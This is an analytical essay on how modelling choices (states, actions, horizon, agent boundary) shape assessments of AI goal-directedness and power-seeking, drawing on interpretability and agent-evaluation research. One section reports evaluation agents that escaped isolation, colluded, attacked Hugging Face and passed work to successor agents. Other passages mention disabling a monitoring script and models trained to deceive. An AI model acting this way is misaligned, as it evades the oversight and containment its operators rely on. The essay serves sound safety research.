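A similar test could help Anna and Ben. Ben could propose an algorithm with a variable for the preferred bay. If he copies that variable's value from a run that ends in bay 2 into a run that would have ended in bay 4, the robot should park in bay 2.

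### When any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network passes this test.

The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible answer, some activations in that layer lead to it. Because of the first, the map can recover the whole input from the activations, calculate the left result itself, and store it in the place set aside for it. Because of the second, the map can convert the altered list into activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map therefore does the work that the researcher credits to the network. (The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one and that the network has enough neurons, in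 a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.)

Under these assumptions, two algorithms that recommend the same actions both fit the robot's network, even if one assigns a value to each bay and the other assigns a single value to being off. A perfect fit would therefore not be evidence for either list of states.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice, even for networks that couldn't do the task. They gave language models a sentence in which one of two named people hands something to the other, and asked for the recipient's name. The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With flexible non-linear maps, this algorithm fitted randomly initialised models perfectly at every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps,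 but with the most flexible map the fit was nearly perfect throughout training.

In an older version of this problem, Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states. The rock is never in the same physical condition twice, so we can label its successive conditions with any automaton's sequence of states. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that didn't arise, and that the automaton's separate parts must correspond to separate parts of the object. Causal abstraction tests the network under changed circumstances, so it rules out Putnam's simple relabelling. But an unrestricted alignment map can scramble the activations before dividing them into parts, which makes the requirement of separate parts easy to satisfy.

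Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking whether the first alone or the second alone is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three units, so they could search it exhaustively.

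Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. When they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement each one, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, up to four tasks. These are toy networks, and the researchers accept that large models might behave differently, though they say someone would have to show why.

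How much this matters depends on what the explanations disagree about. Two incompatible explanations of how a robot computes XOR may have the same implications for whether it avoids shutdown. If every explanation that passes the tests ranks OFF and the jobs the same way, we don't need to know which one is correct. We can't tell from the XOR experiments how often explanations of a system's goals would agree like this.

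### Simpler maps and new inputs

The most common remedy is to allow only linear alignment maps, which can rotate or mix activations but can't carry out an arbitrary calculation on them. Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to linear maps. In their experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only when the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained, and the maps' accuracy roughly followed the model's performance. This suggests that linear maps reveal something the network has learned.

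But the restriction to linear maps assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some variables are encoded in other ways. The choice of map also affects which layers appear to encode a variable. In the task with two pairs, linear maps fitted much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while non-linear maps fitted well in all three. Sutter and colleagues are somewhat inclined towards the linear account but say they can't justify it formally, partly because linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself and may have been learning the task.

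The result can also depend on which linear maps are allowed. The maps in these experiments preserve angles and lengths, so they can rotate activations but can't rescale individual units. Suppose one unit's activation is 5 + charge + boxes and another's is 5 + charge − boxes. A rotation by 45 degrees separates charge from boxes. If we multiply the first unit's activation by 10 and divide its output weights by 10, the network behaves as before, but no rotation can separate the two quantities. A researcher restricted to rotations could therefore find the variables in one network and miss them in another that behaves identically. Allowing any reversible linear map would fix this.

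Another remedy is to test the map on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' maps had low accuracy on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. A map that has memorised its examples would fail this way, so the test can expose a bad fit that looks perfect at first.

Deciding which inputs count as new is difficult. The maps for untrained networks did well on unseen sentences as long as the names were familiar, so an ordinary test on held-out data wouldn't have exposed them. For the robot, a researcher might fit a map using bays 1 to 4 and test it on bay 5. If the map fails, it may have memorised the first four bays, or the network may treat bay 5 differently. To tell which, the researcher must already know something about the distinction under investigation.

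### Directions that the network favours

Some operations in a network act on each unit separately, which limits how we can mix units without changing what the network computes. A ReLU, for example, turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first mix the units using the same formula as before, we get (0, √2), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and unmixing then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Only reordering and positive rescaling always preserve the computation around a ReLU, so the individual units form what researchers call a privileged basis.

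The training method can also favour some directions. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, so its path is the same however we rotate the axes. Adam, a widely used alternative, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. If the gradient is (3, 1), plain gradient descent moves three times as far along the first axis as along the second, while Adam's first step moves equally far along both. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along one of them, both methods move in the same direction. Adam's path therefore depends on the axes, and the trained network could favour some directions as a result, even where no ReLU singles them out.

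A privileged basis removes much of the freedom to redescribe a network, but it doesn't follow that the network stores one meaningful variable per unit. Sutter and colleagues note that most of the evidence that units correspond to meaningful variables is indirect, and that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In their own tests, maps that used the original units usually fitted worst. Even if a unit responded only to bay 4, we could conclude that the network can detect bay 4, but not whether the robot prefers to park there.

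### What different networks have in common

A distinction that appears in many independently trained networks is less likely to be an accident of one network's weights. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge, even between image models and text models.

One way to test this is to give two networks the same set of items, such as pictures and their captions. For each item, researchers find the k other items with the most similar activations in each network, and calculate what fraction of these neighbours the two networks share. Reordering or rotating the units doesn't affect the result, though rescaling them unevenly can. If the networks are unrelated, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1) for n items, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items.

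*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several other measures overstate the similarity of large networks. Wider networks can score higher by chance, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which makes a lucky match more likely. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 such pairs. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items to break any real connection between the networks, repeat the search for the best match, and count only similarity that exceeds these chance results. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappears. Items still have similar neighbours across networks, but the distances between them do not match.

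*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that this agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each network, the paper connects all the items using the set of links with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two networks share. This overlap also tends to increase as vision and language models become more capable. Agreement falls when the lengths of the links must match as well. A low score on the strictest test isn't surprising, since a difference of one part in ten thousand cuts a link's weight to 37%, but the trend also weakens at a less strict setting.

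This kind of agreement is of limited use for merging states. Suppose one network places three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 100. Both have the same nearest neighbours and the same shortest links. But an analyst who wants to merge similar states has to decide how close is close enough, and a cutoff of 5 would merge all three items in the first network and only the first two in the second. Nearest neighbours also depend on the sample of items. If it contains a thousand photographs of bays, a bay's ten nearest neighbours will probably all be other bays, but if it contains only one, that bay's neighbours must be something else.

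Models may also share features because they share training data. If many vision models distinguish numbered bays because their training photographs contain painted numbers, this shows that the distinction is useful for recognising photographs, but the robot's goal may not depend on it.

### World models

Researchers can also learn something about a system's representation without looking at its activations. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains an approximate model of its environment's transition probabilities.

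Their method recovers the probabilities by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose a robot can choose between two tasks. In one, it succeeds if a slippery ramp works on at most three of ten attempts, and in the other, it succeeds if the ramp works on more than three. A competent robot picks the task it is more likely to succeed at. By varying the cutoff and seeing where the robot's choice changes, we can estimate how often the ramp works.

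The guarantee gets stronger as the agent handles longer sequences of goals. If a transition has probability 1/2 and the agent achieves its goals as reliably as possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most 0.1 when the agent handles sequences of up to 51 goals, and at most 0.05 when it handles up to 201. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agent failed completely at some goals. They also prove that such a model can't be recovered from the policy of an agent that optimizes only for the next step, so such an agent doesn't need one.

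The theorem takes the list of states and actions as given, but it suggests a test for Anna and Ben. If the robot can reliably follow instructions about particular bays, including multi-step ones, its policy must contain information about what leads to each bay. Anna's single OFF state would then leave out a distinction that the robot can act on.

This wouldn't show that the robot has any preference between bays when nobody mentions them. The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other, which rules out a permanent OFF state. The test could work in a warehouse where someone switches the robot back on, but not in the one Anna and Ben modelled.

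Richens and colleagues' proof covers only environments that the agent can observe fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses environments that the agent can observe only partially. Richens and colleagues also stress that their result shows only that the information is present in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

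Researchers who look for a world model in a network's activations often train a second system, called a probe, to read the state of the world from those activations, so the model they find may be partly in the probe. They can check by altering the encoded state and seeing whether the agent responds appropriately. But Richens and colleagues warn that expecting an agent to respond consistently to such changes comes close to assuming that it has a causal model.

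### Words and goals in a language model

A language model's vocabulary is one set of labels that an analyst doesn't have to invent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses this vocabulary to interpret activations. For each word or part of a word, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations at a given layer affects the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to build the Jacobian lens, which gives every word a score for any set of activations.

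These scores avoid the problem with symmetries. If we mix the units in a layer and adjust the later weights to compensate, the calculated effects change in the same way, so the scores stay the same. The analyst must still choose how many words to count as active at once. The study usually allows at most 25, a limit it calls "somewhat arbitrary". It uses the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from such a small set of words.

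In one experiment, the researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the "soccer" component of its activations with a "rugby" component, it answered "rugby". They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped each part separately. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the outside part, although the inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. A small part of the activations can therefore have most of the influence on what the model reports. This is partly by design, since the lens is built to find whatever affects the model's words. But the model also struggled with complex reasoning when the researchers suppressed its J-space.

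The lens also gives some evidence about goals. In a model trained to appeal to the biases of the systems that grade its answers, it picked out the words "reward" and "bias". In another, trained to write malicious code, it picked out "secretly" and "trick". Both models had been trained to misbehave, so the researchers knew roughly what to look for. A word such as "trick" also doesn't specify which outcomes the model prefers or how strongly, as a utility function would.

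The absence of a word from the lens's output doesn't show that a network isn't using the corresponding concept. In one test, the model correctly predicted the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, but "adjective" wasn't among the lens's top words. When the researchers asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. The model must have been sensitive to the grammar in both cases. If goals can work in the same way, a robot's preference for staying on could affect its choices without showing up as a word.

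The vocabulary also affects what counts as a distinct concept. The basic version of the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary entry, and the developers fix these entries before training the model. "Off" may have its own entry while "parked in bay 4" needs several, so the lens would detect Anna's state more easily than Ben's, even in a network that used both.

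## States, actions and horizon of a deployed system

A network's activations may fit several lists of states, but every built system also has an interface, the observation and action encodings through which it exchanges information with its surroundings. Turner argues that the interface and the real dynamics of the environment together determine the model, so the analyst has no choice of model to make. He was answering an objection, much like Ben's, that the "game over" state in Pac-Man, after a ghost has caught the player, might really be 5 googolplex states that look alike to us, in which case most goals would favour running into the ghost.

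Turner replies that this is a testable claim about an encoding, and that it is false. A program that plays Pac-Man receives game screens and sends button presses. If the next screen depends only on the current screen and the latest press, the screens are the states of an MDP, and anyone can check how many of them can follow a collision. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, so an interface with 5 googolplex possible screens would need about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits per screen. A screen of 210 by 160 pixels with 128 colours takes 235,200 bits.

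In the warehouse example, Anna and Ben's argument becomes a question they can answer by inspecting the robot. If the worker cuts the power at the storage room door, the robot never receives an observation from a bay, and nothing in its interface corresponds to Ben's five states. If the robot parks by reading a number painted above each bay, Ben's list is closer to the interface but may be too short. Two camera images of the same bay are rarely identical, and an interface made of raw images has a separate state for every pattern of dust and shadow. Under IID reward, images of bays would then compete with images of jobs, and the result would depend partly on the camera.

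The argument is also less tidy when the current observation doesn't show everything that matters. Analysts then use a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which hidden states produce the observations. Turner thinks his point carries over. But if all five bays are dark, a model with one hidden OFF state and a model with five predict the same images. The real warehouse doesn't settle how many OFF states to include, because it has five bays but also thousands of places where a wheel could come to rest. Another commenter worried about rewards that don't pass through the agent's sensors. For example, a supervisor could reward the robot for parking in bay 2 even if the robot can't tell the bays apart.

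### Who chooses the interface

Adam Shimi, another participant in the discussion, accepted that an interface fixes the model but replied that someone still has to choose the interface. For example, Pac-Man could be described with only three states: the start, the ghost, and "live happily ever after". Each direction then leads to one outcome, so neither direction is favoured by most goals.

Shimi suggested that usable models balance simplicity, which favours fewer states and actions, against performance, which requires enough detail to capture subtle cases. This excludes both his three-state Pac-Man, which has too little detail, and Ofer's action log, which is too complex. He expected the remaining models to be similar enough that the verdict on power-seeking would probably stay the same.

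This is sensible advice for an engineer, but the trade-off assumes that we already know which goals matter, because performance can only be judged on a particular task. A robot rewarded for sorting boxes must be able to tell sorting from patrolling, and it needs bay numbers only if some task involves them. Simplicity also matters less when a network can take in whole images or long documents, because nobody has to prune the input by hand.

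Shimi also had a practical worry that if we could discover the right encoding only by watching optimal agents, the theory would be useless as a warning because we would already have run them. Turner answered that we need only the dynamics and the encodings and can work out the rest on paper.

To the main objection, he replied that a prediction doesn't require a single correct interface. We consider the interfaces that people might build, give each one a distribution over the goals that people might assign, and see what the theory predicts. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the warehouse firm will build Anna's interface, a 20% chance that it will build Ben's, and a 10% chance that it will build one that reports only "off" or "running". With IID reward and γ near 1, the probability that "right" is optimal is

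0.7 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 3/8 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.65.

Turner says that such a prediction has no subjective degrees of freedom left. Beliefs about what a firm will build can be right or wrong, but the calculation also used IID reward for all three interfaces, and Anna and Ben originally disagreed about the distribution over goals. Turner also thinks it plausible, though he doesn't claim it, that the choice of interface will make little difference in practice, but in the warehouse that choice can halve the answer.

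### The sales chatbot

Ofer asked Turner about a sales chatbot for which an episode is one exchange with a customer and the state is all the text so far. It is unclear whether that text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser.

Suppose a chatbot sends three messages, each either polite or pushy, and a pushy first message makes the customer leave. Each possible complete transcript has a value drawn independently from the same distribution. If the chatbot keeps writing after the customer leaves, four transcripts begin politely and four begin pushily, so each opening is best with probability 1/2. If the exchange ends when the customer leaves, four transcripts still begin politely but only one begins pushily, so a pushy opening is best with probability 1/5. Turner and Ofer agreed that most goals favour no particular opening when the text always continues.

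Ofer and Turner disagreed about what this implies. Ofer imagined a message that manipulates the customer, takes over computers and secures enormous payments. If such a message exists, a policy that maximises payments must either send it or do at least as well another way. Turner objected that this example concerns one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence concerns most reward functions. He added that nothing in the text model can expand or restrict the chatbot's ability to write, so the model has the same structure as one where an agent fills numbered slots with strings.

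Ofer then replaced the text with the full physical state of an Earth-like world, in which the chatbot's messages appear without a physical cause. Turner replied that a more complicated world doesn't by itself create a tendency. As with the action log, most goals favour no particular message as long as nothing can stop the messages. This can change if the chatbot can lose its ability to act.

Turner seems right about most goals, and Ofer seems right that a sales firm wouldn't choose most of them. The magic text also leaves out the most important fact about a deployed chatbot, that its messages come from a computer someone can switch off. The software may well guarantee three messages in a single exchange, but no software can guarantee that the chatbot will keep running over a year of exchanges.

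Several facts about a deployment are therefore relevant to the choice of model. An analyst can find out whether the software requests more messages after a customer leaves, whether anyone can disconnect the chatbot within the period under study, and whether its messages can affect what it can do later, for instance by bringing in money that pays for its server. The training records show whether its reward depended on the wording of its messages or on recorded payments. A record of past messages, whether kept in the firm's archive or recoverable in principle from the atoms in the room, matters only if the chatbot's training or later inputs depend on it.

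### Tokens, tool calls and tasks

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the commands it writes and returns the results as text. The network produces one token at a time, so Turner's argument seems to imply that each token is an action. Engineers who train these agents use several other units. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a hierarchy of episodes, turns, segments and tokens. It treats each token as an action when a model reasons towards a single answer, and each complete response as an action when a model interacts with an environment. *Agent-R1* (2025) treats a whole round of interaction as one action. *Let It Flow* (2025) uses chunks of text that end in a tool call or the completion of the task, on the grounds that the vast majority of tokens have no external effect.

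If each token is an action and the state is the text so far, the text is an action log like Ofer's, except that engineers actually built this one and it stops growing when the model stops writing. Suppose a model has ten words and a stop symbol, and can write at most three words. It can produce 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 texts, including the empty text from stopping immediately. If each text's value is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, stopping immediately is best with probability 1/1,111. This result describes a preference for longer answers, which is unrelated to resisting shutdown.

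MEG depends heavily on what counts as one action, because MacDermott and colleagues use random choice as the baseline. Suppose an agent has eight tools, writes each tool call as exactly five tokens, and has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The target variable is which tool runs, if any. An agent that picks a tool at random scores 0 if each tool call is an action, but 55.5 out of a possible 57.6 if each token is an action, because random tokens would almost never spell a valid call. The higher score, 96% of the maximum, mostly measures the agent's ability to write valid commands.

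Discounting is also a problem because turns vary in length. A discount of 0.99 per turn is equivalent to about 0.99998 per token if every turn has 500 tokens. At that per-token rate, a turn of 50 tokens multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.999, and a turn of 5,000 tokens multiplies it by 0.90. Discounting by token instead of by turn therefore gives an agent an added reason to think briefly. In the warehouse, an analyst could convert days to hours exactly, but no single rate converts turns to tokens.

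At the other extreme, an analyst could treat each whole task as one action. An agent that disables a monitoring script halfway through a task would then take the same action, "finish the task", as an agent that leaves the script alone. For questions about shutdown or power, it seems best to start by treating each chunk of text that ends in a tool call as one action, because text begins to affect other software through tool calls. Messages to people should also count as actions, since people can act on them even if the agent calls no tool.

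### Context, memory and running time

The smallest plausible state for a language-model agent is its context window, the text the model can currently read. This text rarely describes the whole environment, so *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), with a policy that depends on the history of the interaction. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that the context grows one token at a time within a response, but by a whole block of outside text between responses. It argues that these jumps make it harder to estimate how good each token was.

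*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) provides evidence that the context matters for goals as well as facts. In multi-step coding tasks, it finds a goal-like signal in the outputs of a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to later text. At each step, the models work out the goal and the progress so far from the text, then compare the two to choose the next operation. They don't seem to carry an updated record of the goal from step to step. By controlling what these heads read, the researchers could redirect a model's actions. If deployed agents work in the same way, an analyst who leaves the instructions out of the state omits much of what keeps the agent working toward its goal. An agent whose software replaces old text with a summary might then pursue whatever goal the summary describes.

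Many agents can also save files and read them in a later session. A saved file belongs in the state if it can affect a later choice, even when it isn't in the current context. The rest of the world belongs in the state to the extent that the agent can affect it or the agent's goals may depend on it.

The natural horizon could be one reply, one session or the lifetime of a process that runs for months. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that if a complete response is one action, a single-turn task becomes a contextual bandit, a problem where an agent makes only one choice. The agent then has no later options to preserve. With several turns, the task becomes an ordinary MDP, and keeping options open can help the agent.

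The software's running time limits how many choices the agent can make, but it doesn't determine how far ahead the agent looks. A process could run for a year while choosing every step by its effect on the current request. The widely used "50% time horizon" doesn't measure how far ahead an agent looks either. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains, it is the task duration at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time, so it measures ability and gives little information about what the agent values.

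There is less evidence about agents with a standing mandate, which must decide for themselves when to act. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* argues that current benchmarks extensively measure how agents execute tasks, but only weakly measure whether an agent should have acted at all and on what authority. Even in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, the 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. An analyst assessing a process that runs for months has to extrapolate from much shorter episodes.

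The software around a model can affect how persistent the agent is. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep working until an external check confirms that they have produced the requested number of distinct items. In one set of tasks, a controller that kept track of the remaining work succeeded 25–50% of the time, while the standard controller and one that only checked for completion never succeeded. This experiment compares the same agent in different environments if the agent is the model alone, but it compares agents that differ in persistence if the agent includes the controller. Someone who plans to deploy the model and controller together should count both as the agent.

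### One agent or many

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), treats each run as an agent, and each transcript records one run's actions and reasoning. The report also describes large projects that hundreds of runs carried out together.

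Some evidence supports treating the group as a unit. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal model. They divided up the work, and one coordinating agent was responsible for about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received an assignment from this agent, either directly or through others. Wijk and colleagues caution that the volume of data forced them to delegate much of their analysis to AI systems that were often unreliable.

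Some agents took part in experiments to produce information for the others, at the risk of failing their own task. Whether such behavior seems goal-directed depends on the choice of unit. Suppose ten runs each have a 20% chance of success, and one run can give up its own chance to raise the other nine to 50%. Its own chance falls to 0, while the expected number of successes in the group rises from 2 to 4.5. The run seems to be avoiding its goal if the target variable is its own success, but pursuing one if the target is the number of successes in the group.

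A single run can have a goal about the group, so this explanation doesn't require the group to be the agent. Wijk and colleagues also report that some agents took these risks after coming to believe they had already spoiled their own chances. Such an agent gives up very little by taking the risk, so its choice is weaker evidence of a goal about the group than it first appears.

The choice of unit also affects what counts as shutdown. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that set up the message board passed its work to a newer agent with more resources as its own computing budget ran down. If each run is an agent, the first agent ended and another took over, but if the agent is the continuing project, it survived by changing runs. Testing only whether runs try to extend their own operation would miss this continuity.

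MEG scores for groups and individuals aren't directly comparable because the score adds up over decisions. For one choice between two options, the maximum is 0.69 for a single run and about 832 for 1,200 runs. If all the runs use the same network and receive the same input, their agreement may show no more than a single run would. Interactions also complicate the model. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that look for cheese while reacting to each other's choices. These dependencies form a loop, so an analyst can't treat one mouse's decision as fixed while scoring the other's. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the calculation can grow exponentially. With two options each, 1,200 runs have about 10³⁶¹ possible combinations.

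Whether to model one agent or many depends partly on communication, shared rewards and shared memory. One useful experiment is to block the messages and see which behaviour disappears. The incident also shows that a design document may not describe the whole interface. The evaluation's designers intended 1,200 separate environments, so an analyst who relied on their specification would have left out the messages that made the joint projects possible. Applying Turner's argument requires knowing the interface and dynamics that a system actually has, which its builders may not know.

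### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate a model's goal-directedness from its ability. They define it as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

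Their tests use simulated blocks with heights between 5 and 10 cm. In one task, a model can measure the blocks as often as it likes, with a random error each time, and then must build the tallest possible two-block tower. In a separate test, the model only estimates the height of a block. The researchers use its errors in that test to simulate how tall a tower it could build if it took as much care in the larger task. Other tasks require two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions and irrelevant text.

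Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. They consistently took fewer measurements when estimating the blocks' heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score measures something that isn't specific to one task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

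These scores depend on a baseline and on an estimate of ability. With five blocks, two chosen at random have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. Suppose a separate test of a model's measuring errors gives an estimate that it could average 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm. With random towers as the baseline, as in the researchers' simulation, it scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. If the baseline were random tokens, which would almost never build a tower, the score would be 16/17, or 0.94. If the separate test had allowed fewer measurements and the estimate were only 16 cm, the model would score 1 with the original baseline. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a different breakdown into subtasks could reveal a lack of goal-directedness that theirs missed.

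They also test only for the goal in the prompt. A model that developers have trained to finish quickly may take few measurements because it is pursuing that goal well, but it would score as less goal-directed on this test.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, on grids with 7 to 15 squares per side. The states are positions, the actions are the four directions, and the horizon in the main tests is one and a half times the length of the shortest path. The researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. This directly tests whether a verdict depends on an irrelevant feature of the description, and other evaluations could easily include the same test.

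When researchers added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and only one had a key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers treat the key as a distraction and suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. An analyst whose target variable included the key could instead describe the model as having two goals. To compare these explanations, researchers could change what the key looks like or tell the model explicitly that collecting it is bad.

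The paper also changes the state from the real grid to the grid as the model seems to represent it. The researchers trained a probe to reconstruct a map from the model's activations, then checked whether moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on this map. On average, 57.9% were. In a grid with few walls, about half of all moves lead towards the goal, so chance could produce a fairly high figure, but on the most open grids with any mistakes the figure was 88.4%, well above half. In mazes, where usually only one move in four is right, it was 37.4%. Some apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore be competent pursuit based on a poor map, although the probe used to reconstruct the map is imperfect.

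### Reporting a verdict

An evaluator who reports that an agent is goal-directed or power-seeking should also state how they represented the system: the states, the actions and any baseline over them, the horizon, the boundary, and the goals with their weights. They should then change these choices one at a time and report which changes alter the verdict. The list of variations is most useful if the evaluator also explains what would have to be true of the system for each one to be appropriate.

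Suppose a coding agent is about to end a session with its project unfinished, and it can save a note first. If a later session can read the note, the agent can finish the project in any of three ways or leave it unfinished. Without the note, it can only leave it unfinished. The evaluator wants to know whether most goals favour saving the note, and gives each outcome that a goal can distinguish an independent value, with γ near 1:

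| Representation | Saving is optimal | Not saving is optimal | When it would be appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| one session | 1 | 1 | nobody resumes the project |
| later sessions without notes | 1 | 1 | the software deletes notes between sessions |
| later sessions with notes | 1 | 1/4 | the software gives saved notes to later sessions |
| later sessions, and goals also depend on whether a note exists | 4/5 | 1/5 | training or instructions reward or penalise leaving notes |
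| later sessions, and goals also depend on which of 1,000 wordings the note has | 4,000/4,001 | 1/4,001 | training gives the agent unrelated preferences about each wording |

Ties count as optimal, so the first two rows show no tendency either way. The evaluator can choose among the first three rows by reading the software's settings and asking whether anyone will resume the project. The fourth row requires evidence about training. The last row has by far the most extreme result, but the evaluator should give it almost no weight unless someone can explain why training would produce such preferences. If the settings aren't final, the evaluator can report that the agent has a reason to save notes only if later sessions can read them, and the developers can decide whether to allow that access.
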